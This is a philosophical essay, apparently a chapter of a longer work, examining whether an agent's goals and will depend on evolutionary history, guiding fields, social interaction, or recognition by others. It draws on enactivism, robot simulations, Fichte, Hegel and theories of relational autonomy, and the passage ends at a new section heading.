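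One can soften the theory by counting learning as a kind of selection. If Swampman tries several cafés and keeps returning to the one with the best coffee, his habit now has a history of success that shaped it. On this view, he would begin with no goals and acquire them over several days, but nobody watching him would notice any difference.

### Guidance from a larger field

Babcock and McShea argue that a larger physical structure, which they call a field, surrounds a goal-directed thing and guides it. A bacterium follows a chemical gradient that spreads from its food, and a homing torpedo follows the sound coming from a ship. Both also need working parts, but those parts contain no information about where the target is. Since the field extends over the whole area, it can put the torpedo back on course wherever a current takes it, which explains both persistence and plasticity.

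There is good evidence that many organisms need such guidance. Young sunflowers have an internal daily rhythm, but they stop turning from east to west in a greenhouse with a fixed light. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, also describe experiments on dung beetles, which roll their balls of dung away from the pile in a straight line so that other beetles can't steal them. Beetles fitted with small shields that hid the night sky became disoriented, while those that could see the Milky Way kept going straight.

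But the Milky Way doesn't explain why the beetle cares about getting away. It surrounds many other things that don't use it to go anywhere, as Babcock and McShea acknowledge when they call fields "necessary but not sufficient". In one of their own examples, Arctic mosquitoes can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herds move toward places with fewer mosquitoes. The mosquito population therefore works like a chemical gradient. A bird that eats mosquitoes could follow the same gradient in the opposite direction. Since the field is the same for both animals, it can't explain why they have opposite goals.

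Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves toward light when young and away from it later because a gene has switched. They answer that two goal-directed systems are involved. Light guides the organism, and a larger chemical field inside its body probably guides the switch. Evolution shaped that chemical field, a process they describe as guidance by an "ecological" field. This may well be right, but then the explanation of why the organism avoids light ends with its ancestors, and the externalist is relying on history much as Millikan does.

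For animals with brains, McShea and Babcock's *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024) instead proposes that a desire is a field in the brain, larger and longer-lasting than the thoughts and movements it guides. For example, a man walking to the post office stops to talk to a neighbour, and then a dog chases him off the pavement, but each time his desire to post the letter puts him back on his way. McShea's earlier paper *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants and cares are physical things and that no chain of pure logic can end in a want or a care.

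This at least puts the caring in the man rather than in the street. But McShea and Babcock call the proposal speculative and admit that they have no positive evidence for it. Such a desire is also external only to the man's thoughts, not to the man. They reply that "internal" and "external" always depend on the level one is describing. That is reasonable, but it means a goal could be external in their sense and still be entirely his own.

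Their account also applies very widely. McShea and Babcock accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally compared with a dung beetle, which has many more nested levels of guidance. Garcia-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that this blurs an important difference between processes that simply run down toward greater entropy, or disorder, and living systems, which use such processes to keep themselves from running down. Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, similarly note that the account does not distinguish a missile that follows heat from a bacterium that follows sugar.

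A biologist might not mind, because a common structure could help her find out how both reach their targets. It matters more if the question is whose goals they are. Babcock and McShea deliberately model all purpose on artefacts, which get their purposes from outside. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, argues that cybernetics and evolutionary biology also adopted "artifact models" of purpose. If so, that may explain why none of these accounts easily separates a goal of one's own from one supplied by something else.

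### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Daniel Dennett thought we could settle whether something has goals without first finding a special mechanism or history. To predict a chess computer's next move, we could trace its circuits or study its program, but it is usually much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He used the term "intentional systems" for systems whose behaviour we can explain or predict by ascribing mental states to them (Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). A lectern doesn't qualify, because we can predict that it will stay where it is without assuming that it wants to.

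Critics object that this makes goals depend on the observer. Dennett himself imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance, so we might seem to have goals from our point of view but not from theirs.

Dennett replied that the Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he telephoned an order for shares. But unless they also saw that very different movements and sounds would have placed the same order, they would miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone uses it.

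I find this a convincing answer to the charge that we make goals up. It doesn't show that the goals belong to the agent in any deeper sense, because the chess computer's behaviour has a real pattern too, even though its programmers decided what counts as winning. This probably wouldn't have troubled Dennett, who doubted that there was any deeper sense.

### Which goals survive isolation?

The table covers each kind of isolation separately. An example of environmental isolation would be a living brain in a vat, with no signals going in or out.

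| Account | Social isolation | Environmental isolation | Historical isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetic | Goals survive, because feedback doesn't have to come from another agent. | Goals that concern outside objects lose their feedback, but on later versions the brain could still regulate its own states. | Goals survive, because a feedback loop that formed by chance corrects errors as well as any other. |
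| Selected effects | Goals survive, because what selection favoured in an agent's ancestors doesn't depend on whom it meets. | Goals survive, because a desire keeps its function even when the brain can't carry it out. | Goals don't survive, because selection never favoured any of the agent's parts, though it might acquire goals by learning. |
| Externalist | Goals survive, because light or a chemical gradient can guide an agent that has no company. | Goals that need an outside field are lost, but fields within the brain could still guide smaller parts of it. | Goals survive, because a field can guide a new duplicate, though evolution can't explain why the duplicate responds as it does. |
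| Interpretive | Goals survive, because the agent's behaviour has to be predictable but nobody has to be there to predict it. | It is doubtful that goals survive, because the brain produces no behaviour to predict, unless one counts what it would do if reconnected. | Goals survive, because Swampman is as predictable as Davidson was. |

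## Do an agent's goals depend on interaction with others?

According to the basic enactive account and its main rivals, an agent can have goals without ever meeting another agent. But much of what people want involves other people. A woman who hopes to win an argument needs someone to argue with, and her friends have probably influenced even her taste in music a lot. Some enactivists conclude that nobody can explain human goals by studying one agent at a time.

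In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) took the enactive idea that an agent evaluates its surroundings by what they mean for it, and extended it to encounters between agents. They argued that when people talk or dance together, much of their understanding arises in the interaction itself, so they rarely need to work out what the other is thinking. They opposed a common picture of social life in which each person observes the other and infers her thoughts, much as a scientist tests a hypothesis. They compared this picture to Hitchcock's *Rear Window*, whose hero spends his days watching his neighbours through a window.

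### From coordinated movement to shared meaning

Two pendulum clocks on the same wall can synchronise because each makes the wall vibrate slightly, which nudges the other. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call this coordination, which they define as a non-accidental correlation between the behaviours of systems that influence each other, once did, or have both been influenced by something else. People walking on a busy road aren't necessarily coordinated, but they may be if they are all walking the same way, for example to the same demonstration.

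Coordination doesn't take much intelligence, and people find it hard to avoid. Schmidt and O'Brien asked pairs of people to swing pendulums by hand without synchronizing. The pairs succeeded when they couldn't see each other, but tended to synchronize when they could. Coordination can also be loose. An adult and a small child have different natural strides, yet they stay together on a walk because the adult slows down now and then and the child skips a step or two.

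De Jaegher and Di Paolo argue that people make sense of things by moving, as when someone finds out how soft a sponge is by squeezing it. They count speaking as a kind of movement too. If people can coordinate their movements, then they can also coordinate how they make sense of things, which De Jaegher and Di Paolo call participatory sense-making. Each person's understanding changes during the interaction, and meanings can arise that neither person would have reached alone.

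In one of their examples, a woman on a video call with a slow connection praises a presentation and hears nothing for a moment. Expecting disagreement, she adds that it was good if you're into that kind of work, and her colleague replies that someone has to do it. He may have liked the presentation as much as she did, but the delay led both of them to talk it down.

In charades, players can develop a gesture together. A player draws a square in the air, and his team guesses "box" and then "picture". He mimes pulling something open, and they guess "cupboard". So he pushes outward, leans forward and looks from side to side, and someone shouts "Window!" The wrong guesses helped shape the gesture, which the team can now use again.

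The argument is weakest where it moves from coordinated movement to coordinated meaning. The people with the pendulums synchronized their movements without coming to agree about anything. Charades is a more convincing case, but mainly because one can see how each guess changed the next gesture, which would be just as clear without the pendulum example. The players also wanted to guess the title before the first gesture, and that goal stayed the same even as the game changed what they understood.

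### Two people in a corridor

Not every influence between people is a social interaction. People who wait for a bus in a crowd warm one another up, but nobody regulates this. On De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition, a social interaction has to meet two conditions:

1. The agents regulate how they influence each other, in such a way that a pattern forms between them and sustains itself for a time.
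2. Each agent stays autonomous, although the interaction may widen or narrow what it can do.

The second condition separates dancing with a partner from carrying a doll around the dance floor. The first is more surprising, because it gives the interaction an autonomy of its own, similar to the organisational closure of a cell. Their main example is two people who meet in a narrow corridor and step to the same side. Both now have free space only on the other side, so both step across and block each other again. Each pair of sidesteps leaves them face to face, which prompts the next. This continues until one of them does something else, such as stopping and saying "after you".

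One or two repeats could be chance. If both people picked a side at random each time, they would block each other three more times in a row in one case out of eight. The pattern sustains itself only if their position makes another block more likely than random choice would. If their position raised the probability from 50 to 80 per cent, because the free space is on the same side for both, they would block each other three more times in a row in about half of all cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

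The example shows that an interaction can continue even though everyone in it wants it to stop. De Jaegher and Di Paolo also conclude that the interaction can't be reduced to individual actions or intentions, which is a much stronger claim. Neither person intends the interaction, but someone who knew where each of them was looking, and how each reacts to a gap, could predict it step by step. Before they met, both people already wanted to get past, and they still want to during the interaction. The interaction gets in the way of their goals, so it isn't yet a case of goals that depend on interaction.

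### How company changes what people want

De Jaegher and Froese argue more directly that interaction shapes individual agents, and list a number of ways in which it can do so. One is that people form new intentions during an encounter. In Hitchcock's *North by Northwest*, Roger Thornhill is running from the police on a train when he bumps into Eve Kendall, and they get into a corridor tangle. He had wanted to get through the carriage as fast as possible, but he ends up stepping into the compartment she has just left, and perhaps he now wants to meet her. De Jaegher and Froese allow that such an intention may have been latent all along, in which case the encounter would only have brought it out. (The film is a slightly unlucky choice, because Eve turns out to have reasons of her own for meeting him.)

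Interaction can also complete an action. A man might hold out a cup to a friend without having decided whether to give it to her or only show it. If she takes it, he has given it to her. Giving requires someone who receives, so the other person is part of the act. But the motive to give can exist without the other person taking part. A man whose friend refuses his present still wanted to give it to her, and the castaway could carve a bird for his uncle without knowing that the uncle had died.

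De Jaegher and Froese take an example from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that pointing grows out of grasping. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and an attentive parent passes it to her. After this has happened many times, reaching becomes a way of asking, and later the child points at things to draw someone's attention to them. De Jaegher and Froese offer this as something we can imagine happening, not as a finding. If it is right, the baby wanted the toy before anyone helped her, but she could hardly have come to want someone else to look at it without a history of people responding to her.

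An interaction can also make people less able to act on what they want. De Jaegher and Froese cite Isabela Granic's research on parents and teenagers whose exchanges had become aggressive. Either side can find such a pattern very hard to break, and someone from outside may need to intervene.

Their most ambitious claim about individuals is that socialised agents remain social even when alone. People talk to themselves, follow social norms in private and think in a language they learned from others. The castaway may scold himself for laziness in his uncle's voice. But a tennis player also keeps her strokes after her coach has left. The lasting effects of company don't show that company is part of a lone person's motives. They are also no evidence about an agent that never had company.

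### Context, enabling condition or constituent?

In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) distinguish three roles that interaction might play in a person's mental processes. It can be a context that affects a process, an enabling condition without which the process would not happen, or a constituent, which is part of the process itself. They think interaction is sometimes more than a context and can "complement and even replace individual mechanisms". They are writing about how people understand one another, but the same distinction applies to goals, such as a girl's wish to play the violin.

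| Role of interaction | What it would mean for the girl | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She practises longer when her friends are listening. | She practises just as long when nobody is there. |
| Enabling condition | She would never have wanted to play if she had grown up without other people. | A child who grew up without other people comes to want the same thing. |
| Constituent | Her dealings with other people are part of her wanting to play. | She wants it in just the same way while nothing is passing between her and anyone else. |

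The first claim is easy to believe, and the second is likely for something as cultural as the violin. The third is hard to accept for a girl practising scales in an empty house. A defender could say that her past dealings with other people count, but would then have to explain why they are part of her wish and not just its origin. The third claim is more plausible for a string quartet, whose players may slow down together at the end of a phrase because each adjusts to the others, without any one of them having planned to.

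### Finding another person by touch

An experiment that Auvray, Lenay and Stewart published in 2009 is the best-known evidence that an interaction can do something the people in it can't do separately. Two blindfolded people sat in separate rooms. Each used a computer mouse to move an avatar left and right along a line whose ends joined up. Whenever the avatar passed over an object, a device tapped the player's finger. Each player could come across:

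- a fixed object;
- the other player's avatar;
- a moving lure, which stayed at a constant distance from the other player's avatar and copied all its movements.

Players felt the same tap whether they met a fixed object, the other player's avatar or the lure. After practising telling fixed objects from moving ones, they had to click whenever they thought they had met each other. This was difficult because the avatar and the lure moved in the same way. The only difference was that both players felt a tap when their avatars met, but only one did when a player ran into the lure.

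The players mostly found each other. Yet De Jaegher and Froese report that a player who had come across the lure was about as likely to click as one who had come across the avatar. The players clicked on the avatar more often because they met it more often. Suppose a player meets the avatar 60 times and the lure 20 times, and clicks in a quarter of her encounters with each. She makes 15 correct clicks and 5 wrong ones, so three quarters of these clicks are right even though she can't tell the two objects apart.

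The avatars met more often because a player who feels a tap usually turns back to feel it again. When two avatars meet, both players turn back, so they hover around each other. When a player finds the other player's lure, the other player feels nothing and soon moves on, taking the lure along.

De Jaegher and Froese say that the task has no individual solution. This seems too strong, because De Jaegher and Di Paolo had already accepted that a player could conceivably solve it alone by noticing whether the thing she touched responded to her movements. The players evidently didn't do this. The experiment shows that an interaction can solve a problem that the people in it aren't solving individually, but it doesn't show that they were unable to.

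It is also weaker evidence about goals than about perception. The experimenters asked the players to find each other, so both players had this goal before they touched anything. Each could have kept searching even if the line had been empty. Their success also depended on their individual goals, since the avatars would not have hovered around each other unless both players were searching.

In a simulation by Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2008), agents had trouble telling a partner from a fixed object, because going back and forth over either one produced similar signals. However, two agents moving in opposite directions pass each other in half the time, so each senses the other as half as wide. The agents stayed with objects that seemed narrow. De Jaegher and Froese call the perceived size a "social construct", because it depends on how both agents are moving. A sceptic could answer that a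 passing train also seems shorter to a passenger travelling the other way, and that this doesn't make the train part of the passenger's mind.

### Simulated robots with two neurons

In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) looked for effects of interaction on agents' neural activity. They simulated pairs of round robots in an empty arena. Each robot gave off a sound, heard its partner through two sensors and moved with two motors. Its brain was two connected neurons between the sensors and the motors. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them at random, adjusted these brains over 500 generations, selecting only for the entropy of the neurons' activity.

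Entropy here measures how evenly the activity spreads over its possible values. If a single neuron's range is divided into four bands, its entropy is 0 bits when it always stays in one band, 1 bit when it splits its time equally between two, and 2 bits, the maximum, when it uses all four equally. Dividing the entropy by the maximum gives a scale from 0 to 1.

Candadai and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times with interacting pairs and 100 times with isolated robots, and kept the best result of each run. The interacting robots reached significantly higher entropy than the isolated ones. When the researchers switched off the sensors of robots that had evolved in pairs, these robots' entropy fell below that of the robots that had evolved alone. Their activity was more complex only while they interacted, and evolving in pairs had not given them more complex brains.

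The researchers also paired robots with a "ghost", which replayed movements from an earlier trial and did not respond to the live robot. One pair of robots had reached entropies of 0.76 and 0.88 together. When one was replaced by its ghost, the other's entropy fell to 0.47, at least 38 per cent below its earlier level. Most of the other robots also lost entropy with a ghost, and those that had reached the highest levels tended to lose the most.

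The isolated robots could not produce the same patterns for a mathematical reason. One can draw the state of two neurons as a point on a sheet of paper, with equations that determine where the point moves next. Its path can never cross itself, because the equations would have to send the point in two directions from the crossing. A path that stays on the sheet without crossing itself eventually settles at a resting point or into a repeating loop. With a third neuron, the point moves in three dimensions, so its path can pass over itself and wander without ever repeating. Two robots that hear each other form a system with more than three variables. The activity of one robot's neurons is then only part of the system's state, so its path on the sheet can cross itself even where the path of the whole system doesn't.

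This limit applies to a robot that receives no input. The isolated robots had no partner and nothing else to hear or see. An irregularly flickering light could remove the limit just as another robot does. The ghost is a better test of social interaction itself, since its movements were as complex as the live partner's. But the robots had evolved with partners that responded, and they had no chance to adapt to one that didn't.

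Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues (2021), in *Shrunken Social Brains?*, report that in their earlier work, robots that evolved with an unresponsive partner could also reach high complexity. A responsive partner therefore seems helpful but not necessary. In a new simulation, they tested whether company can make up for a smaller brain, a question prompted by evidence that human brains shrank when people began to live in large settlements. They found no significant difference in entropy between two-neuron robots that evolved in pairs and three-neuron robots that evolved alone (p = 0.79), but with only ten runs per condition, they could easily have missed a real difference. They also estimated how many variables are needed to describe a neuron's activity, and this number was higher on average for the paired two-neuron robots than for the solitary three-neuron ones.

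Neural entropy does not measure motivation, regardless of what raises it. A neuron that responded only to random static could score close to the maximum. The measure also does not depend on the order of a neuron's activity, so a neuron that steps through its four bands in a fixed sequence scores the same as one that jumps between them at random. Candadai and colleagues cite studies that link high neural entropy to consciousness and better motor learning, but even if high entropy reliably indicates a capable brain, it may not indicate that the agent wants anything.

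The robots moved toward each other and away again in an elaborate pattern that nobody had programmed, which made them look as if they wanted company. However, the algorithm would have favoured them just as much if they had reached the same entropy at opposite ends of the arena. The researchers chose the standard of success, and the robots had nothing to lose by missing it. De Jaegher and Froese write that no existing robot is an agent in the enactive sense, because robots don't produce their own norms. By that standard, a simulation like this can show how contact changes an agent's activity, but not that an agent's norms depend on contact.

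### Is "interaction" too vague?

Schönherr and Westra (2017), in *Beyond 'Interaction'*, welcome experiments in which people really interact, but they think the enactive definition of interaction obscures what such experiments find. Their main objection is to the word "autonomy". In the enactivists' technical sense, a bacterium is autonomous, so two cells that cross paths in a dish would be interacting. A mugging should count too, since the victim remains a self-sustaining system throughout, yet the enactivists exclude coercion that destroys someone's autonomy. If autonomy means acting on a law of one's own choosing, as it did for Kant, then small children probably don't have it, and hardly anything counts as an interaction.

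They propose a simpler definition, on which people interact when they mutually and knowingly affect one another's actions. "Knowingly" excludes two neighbours who keep sweeping the same leaves onto each other's lawns, each thinking the wind blew them back.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo had a partial answer to the mugging example. A person has several identities at once, for example as a living body, an employee and a speaker. Someone who loses his job during a conversation stops being an employee but can still reply. The mugging could remain a social interaction as long as the victim keeps some of his identities. But this makes the definition harder to apply, because one has to decide in each case which identities matter. The simpler definition also has a problem. Schönherr and Westra count the finger-tap experiment as interactive, but its players couldn't tell when they were affecting each other,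 so it is doubtful that they did so knowingly.

Their practical worry is that the effect of another person's mere presence can be mistaken for an effect of interaction. In an experiment by Elekes and colleagues, two people sat on opposite sides of a flat screen, and each had to check whether the numeral on it matched a number they heard. Neither had any reason to pay attention to the other. They were still slower with a numeral such as 6, which looked like a 9 to the other person, but only when the other person was checking numbers too. An experiment that compares people who are together with people who are alone would show effects like this even if interaction had no effect.

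Believing that one is interacting may also be enough. Cavallo and colleagues scanned people's brains while they could look into a partner's eyes through a mirror. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in thinking about others, depended on whether participants knew that the partner was looking at them, not on whether their eyes met. If motivation worked in the same way, a completely isolated agent could get whatever motivation company provides by wrongly believing that it had company.

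Schönherr and Westra conclude more broadly that people's belief that they are interacting, not interaction itself, makes the difference in research on social cognition. But enactivists have good evidence that belief isn't always enough to explain the results, and that it can matter whether someone is really responding. Murray and Trevarthen let two-month-old babies interact with their mothers over live video. When the researchers replaced the live picture with a recording from earlier in the same session, the babies became upset, although the mother on the screen was as lively as before. A baby of that age surely has no opinion about whether a broadcast is live, though she may expect her mother to respond to her. In the finger-tap experiment, the players didn't know which moving object was the lure, so a difference in belief can't explain why they met the avatar more often.

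### Causes and constituents

In *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, Herschbach finds problems with how enactivists divide the roles of social interaction into contextual, enabling and constitutive, and he proposes a mechanistic alternative. Schönherr and Westra cite him and the philosopher Peter Carruthers for the charge that enactivists confuse causes with constituents.

Explaining something by a mechanism means finding the parts whose organised activity produces it, and those parts depend on what is being explained. When two pianists play a duet, both are parts of the mechanism that keeps them in time. If one of them wants to go home, the other's wrong notes may be a cause, but the mechanism that produces the wish is in the person who has it. Enactivists can therefore be right that an interaction is part of a joint activity without being right about either person's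 motives.

The best enactive reply is that researchers can study an interaction, and even change it, in its own right. Brancazio (2023), in *Interactive agential dynamics*, argues that interactions can support or limit what an agent does without being reducible to the agents involved. One example is a computer model of flocking, in which every particle keeps adjusting its direction to match its neighbours. This alone produces a flock. Researchers can then disturb the matching, much as fog would disturb a flock of starlings, and above a certain level of disturbance the flock breaks up. The disturbance changes how the particles affect one another without changing the particles themselves.

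This is a fair argument for including interactions in explanations of what agents do. An individualist could still say that the fog changes what each bird sees. The model also applies equally well to birds and to tiny particles, which don't want anything, so it can't show that interaction is part of wanting something.

De Jaegher and Froese conclude that social factors largely determine human agency, which is compatible with a purely causal influence. In a note, they respond to a reviewer who asked whether one could build a "solipsistic" machine, with human-level agency but no social cognition. They answer that it might be possible, although the effort would be immense and unnecessary. They thereby concede that interaction may not be part of what such agency is, because if it were, no amount of effort would be enough. Here they defend social interaction as the easier route to human-level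 agency.

They mention autistic people and people with Möbius syndrome (who can't make facial expressions) as a sign that the other route might exist. Some of these people may learn to use reasoning to compensate for a lack of social fluency. But all of them grew up among other people, so they are poor evidence about an agent that never had company.

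## Does having a will require recognition by others?

A hermit grew up in a village and moved to a hut in the mountains at forty. He has lived there contentedly for twenty years, growing beans and speaking to no one. He clearly wants things, since he goes out and digs when he is hungry. To have a will, he must also be able to take some of his motives as his own. A bacterium swimming toward sugar can't do this, but a smoker who is desperate to quit can, even if she often gives in, because she sides with one of her desires against another.

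From 1971 onwards, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained this through desires about desires. The smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and another to leave it alone. She also has a second-order desire that the wish to leave it alone be the one she acts on. In Frankfurt's view, a desire is fully one's own when one identifies with it wholeheartedly. The hermit sometimes misses the tavern, but he doesn't want that longing to determine what he does, and he stays where he is. He therefore has a will on Frankfurt's account, which doesn't refer to other people.

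Several philosophical traditions hold that having a will requires other people. This could mean that without other people, nobody could acquire a will, keep one, or know that they had one. A hermit who had company as a child is a test case for only the second and third claims.

### Fichte's summons

In *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796), the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte argued that nobody can find herself free unless someone else calls on her to act freely. He began with a puzzle about how self-consciousness could start. To be aware of herself as an agent, a person must be aware that she can change something, such as a stone she could lift. She must notice the stone before she can decide to lift it. But Fichte also held that nobody can perceive an object without being aware of herself as active. Noticing the stone would therefore already require self-consciousness, which would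 require an earlier object, and so on without end.

To stop this regress, Fichte looked for a moment in which the object a person perceives is her own power to act. This seems contradictory, because an object limits what we can do, whereas free action is up to us. He thought a summons (*Aufforderung*) combines the two. Suppose a father holds out his arms to his small daughter and asks whether she is coming. She perceives something outside herself, but she understands from it that she could go to him or stay where she is. If she stays, she has still made a choice. If he had picked her up instead, she would have moved without learning that she could choose.

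Fichte then argued that a summons can come only from a rational being. Calling on someone to act freely has no point unless the caller thinks that person can understand and respond. We may learn from a storm, but it doesn't happen in order to teach us. Anyone who understands a summons must therefore believe that another rational being exists.

A summons is probably not the only way for an agent to discover her power to act. A baby who kicks and sees the mobile above her cot swing may discover it without anyone calling on her. Fichte could reply that she learns only that her kicks move the mobile, as a draught might, and not that she could have kept still. This reply is fair for the baby but less convincing for someone who takes the left fork of a path one day and the right fork the next, because she has some reason to think that both were open to her.

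Fichte also called the summons "upbringing", and concluded that human beings become human only among other human beings. He saw that this raises the question of who brought up the first human couple. No human being could have done it, yet his proof allowed no exceptions. He answered that a spirit looked after them until people could bring up one another, citing "an old, venerable document", evidently the book of Genesis.

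The same question applies to the spirit. If nobody summoned it, at least one rational being is free without a summons. Fichte could point out that his theorem covers only finite rational beings, which would exempt God. This reply is consistent, but it gives anyone who doesn't believe in such a spirit a reason to doubt the proof.

A more modern answer is that there was no first couple. Nobody was the first speaker of French, because Latin changed so slowly that children always understood their parents. Similarly, the calls that apes make to their young might have turned into summonses over thousands of generations. But this requires self-consciousness to come in degrees, and if it does, Fichte's puzzle is much weaker. A creature with a dim sense of its own activity could use it to perceive objects a little better, which could sharpen that sense, and the process could start without a summons.

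The hermit's parents and teachers summoned him thousands of times, and Fichte's argument doesn't imply that he needs to hear from them again. Fichte did think that people who meet can know each other as free only if each leaves the other room to act. If a traveller came to the hermit's spring, for example, he could show that he recognised her as free by waiting while she drank. But this condition doesn't apply while the hermit is alone.

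At most, then, Fichte shows that people need others to learn that they have a will. He would have claimed more, because he thought that an activity is free only if the agent is conscious of determining it herself. On his view, someone who had never discovered her freedom would not yet be free. On Frankfurt's account, a woman could want a particular desire to move her to act, and act on it, without ever thinking of herself as free.

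### Hegel on desire and recognition

G. W. F. Hegel made recognition even more central in his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Its fourth chapter starts with desire. A hungry woman treats an apple as something that is there for her, and she proves it by eating the apple. But her satisfaction doesn't last. She will soon need another apple, so she depends on the things she meant to master.

In Hegel's account, a self-conscious agent needs something that can give way to her and still exist afterwards. Only another person can do this, because a person can choose to set their own wishes aside and go on existing. Hegel concluded that self-consciousness finds satisfaction only in another self-consciousness. J. N. Findlay's summary in *Hegel-by-HyperText Resources* describes ordinary desire as an undeveloped version of what two people achieve when they recognise each other.

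The recognition has to be mutual. In Hegel's best-known passage, two people fight for recognition until one gives in and becomes the other's bondsman. The winner, now the lord, has the bondsman's recognition, but it means little to him because he doesn't regard the bondsman as an equal.

Hegel didn't deny that a being that met only things would have desires and could eat, drink and feel certain of itself. But he wrote that even when two people have just met, each one's self-certainty is "still without truth", because the other hasn't yet confirmed it. The same would be true of a being that had never met anyone. He also made the stronger claim that self-consciousness exists only as something acknowledged. *The Independence and Dependence of Self-Consciousness* (2009) takes this to be the key lesson of the passage.

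One objection is that a belief doesn't need confirmation to be true. If a hermit is sure he has a toothache, he is right, even if nobody else ever knows. A Hegelian could reply that having a will is more like owning a house, since a person owns a house only if others are supposed to respect her claim to it. This reply works if a will is a kind of status. If it is a capacity, as this debate usually assumes when it asks whether a lone agent could have one, then it is more like being able to swim. A woman who has only ever swum alone can still swim, though she may be unsure how well.

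Hegel himself described another way to find confirmation. The bondsman has to work on things for his lord, and he comes to see his own mind in what he makes because it lasts, unlike food, which is used up when eaten. The hermit could see himself in his beehives in the same way, and the castaway in his carved birds. Hegel thought that the bondsman's fear and service were also necessary, so he wouldn't have accepted the hermit's case as it stands. But he argued that things can't satisfy self-consciousness on the grounds that desire uses them up, which doesn't apply to a beehive.

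### Relational autonomy

Modern philosophers usually discuss these questions in terms of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, being autonomous means acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own, which is close to having a will in the sense used here. Many feminists at first distrusted the idea because they associated it with the "self-made man" who needs nobody. Others wanted to keep the idea but change the conception of the person behind it. In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar used the name "relational autonomy" for accounts that treat people as embedded in social relationships which shape their identities. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, points out that treating people this way no longer distinguishes one theory from another, since even Frankfurt's theory is compatible with it.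 Philosophers still disagree about whether relationships only cause autonomy or are also part of what it is.

On causal accounts, parents, teachers and friends help a child learn to reflect on what she wants, and an oppressive upbringing can stunt this ability. Other people can also damage it later. The philosopher Paul Benson imagined an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical science of her day, so she comes to think her own judgement is worthless, although she reasons as well as ever. Mackenzie holds that people can sustain a sense of their authority to speak for themselves only if others recognise it.

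Benson's case makes it plausible that contempt can destroy this sense of authority, but not that the mere absence of respect would. The hermit has nobody to respect him, but also nobody to belittle him. Prisoners often deteriorate in solitary confinement, but unlike the hermit, they didn't choose to be alone.

Philosophers who want a constitutive account are often dissatisfied with how Frankfurt's account treats Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and moves to another city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. Since she seems to identify wholeheartedly with deferring to him, Frankfurt's account implies that she is autonomous. It also implies that a person is autonomous when a hypnotist has implanted both a desire and the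 wish to be moved by it.

John Christman addresses the hypnotist case by considering how a desire arose. Suppose the hermit came to love solitude because other children mocked his stammer. On Christman's test, this love is his own if he wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on that history, and if his upbringing hasn't left him unable to reflect properly. Other people helped cause the desire, but whether it is his own depends on his psychology, so Christman's account is only causally relational. Benson objected that the more deeply an upbringing has shaped someone, the less likely she is to resist it even when she sees what it did, so the test may count the Deferential Wife's desires as her own too.

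Marina Oshana thinks no psychological test can be enough for autonomy. In her view, autonomous people must actually have power and authority over the important matters in their lives. The Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

Suppose the hermit is a monk who has vowed obedience to an abbot and is glad he did. The abbot could order him back to the monastery tomorrow, and he would have to go. On Oshana's account he seems to lack autonomy, because his way of life continues only as long as the abbot permits it. If the abbot died and nobody took over his authority, the hermit would gain autonomy without noticing any difference.

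Christman objects that Oshana has built an ideal of social equality into her definition, so that nobody who willingly lives under someone else's authority could be autonomous. Others find it disrespectful to tell a competent woman that her considered choice isn't autonomous because of the society she lives in. *Defending Relational Autonomy* (Humphries, 2025) responds to the charges that accounts like Oshana's build in such ideals and invite paternalism. Even if that defence succeeds, Oshana's examples mainly show that people can take away one another's control over their lives. It would be odd to infer that someone needs other people to have such control, since a hermit with no abbot has nobody to take it away.

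The obstacle needn't be another person. Joseph Raz imagined a woman on a desert island whom a wild animal hunts day and night. He denied that she could be autonomous, because she can do nothing except try to survive. If he is right, autonomy depends on having a decent range of options, which an island with fresh water and no predators might provide.

### Definitions that mention other people

A definition of autonomy can mention other people without implying that an autonomous person needs any around her. A raincoat is waterproof in the desert, even though the definition of "waterproof" mentions water. Garnett, in *The Autonomous Life*, defines autonomy entirely in social terms, as resistance to subjection to other people's wills. On this view, someone who is easy to manipulate isn't autonomous, even if she never meets a manipulator. A hermit who was always hard to manipulate therefore stays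 autonomous when he lives alone. If he left the village because he could never say no to his neighbours, living alone protects him but doesn't make him autonomous.

Andrea Westlund similarly defines autonomy as a disposition to hold oneself answerable to outside criticism. She compares two religious women who both accept a subordinate position, only one of whom is prepared to consider and respond to other people's objections. On her account, that woman is autonomous even if no objection ever convinces her. The hermit could have the same disposition, which he would show by taking it seriously if a traveller asked why he had left his family. He most likely acquired the disposition by answering to other people, but he can keep it while living alone.

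In *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund argues that sovereign authority over one's choices involves normative powers that depend partly on other people's recognition. Promising and giving permission are examples. A woman whose "no" nobody treats as a refusal has lost something important, even if she knows clearly what she wants. This supports Hegel's idea that being a free agent is partly a matter of status. The hermit doesn't need that status to decide which beans to plant, but he would need it to sell his land.

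### Personhood through community

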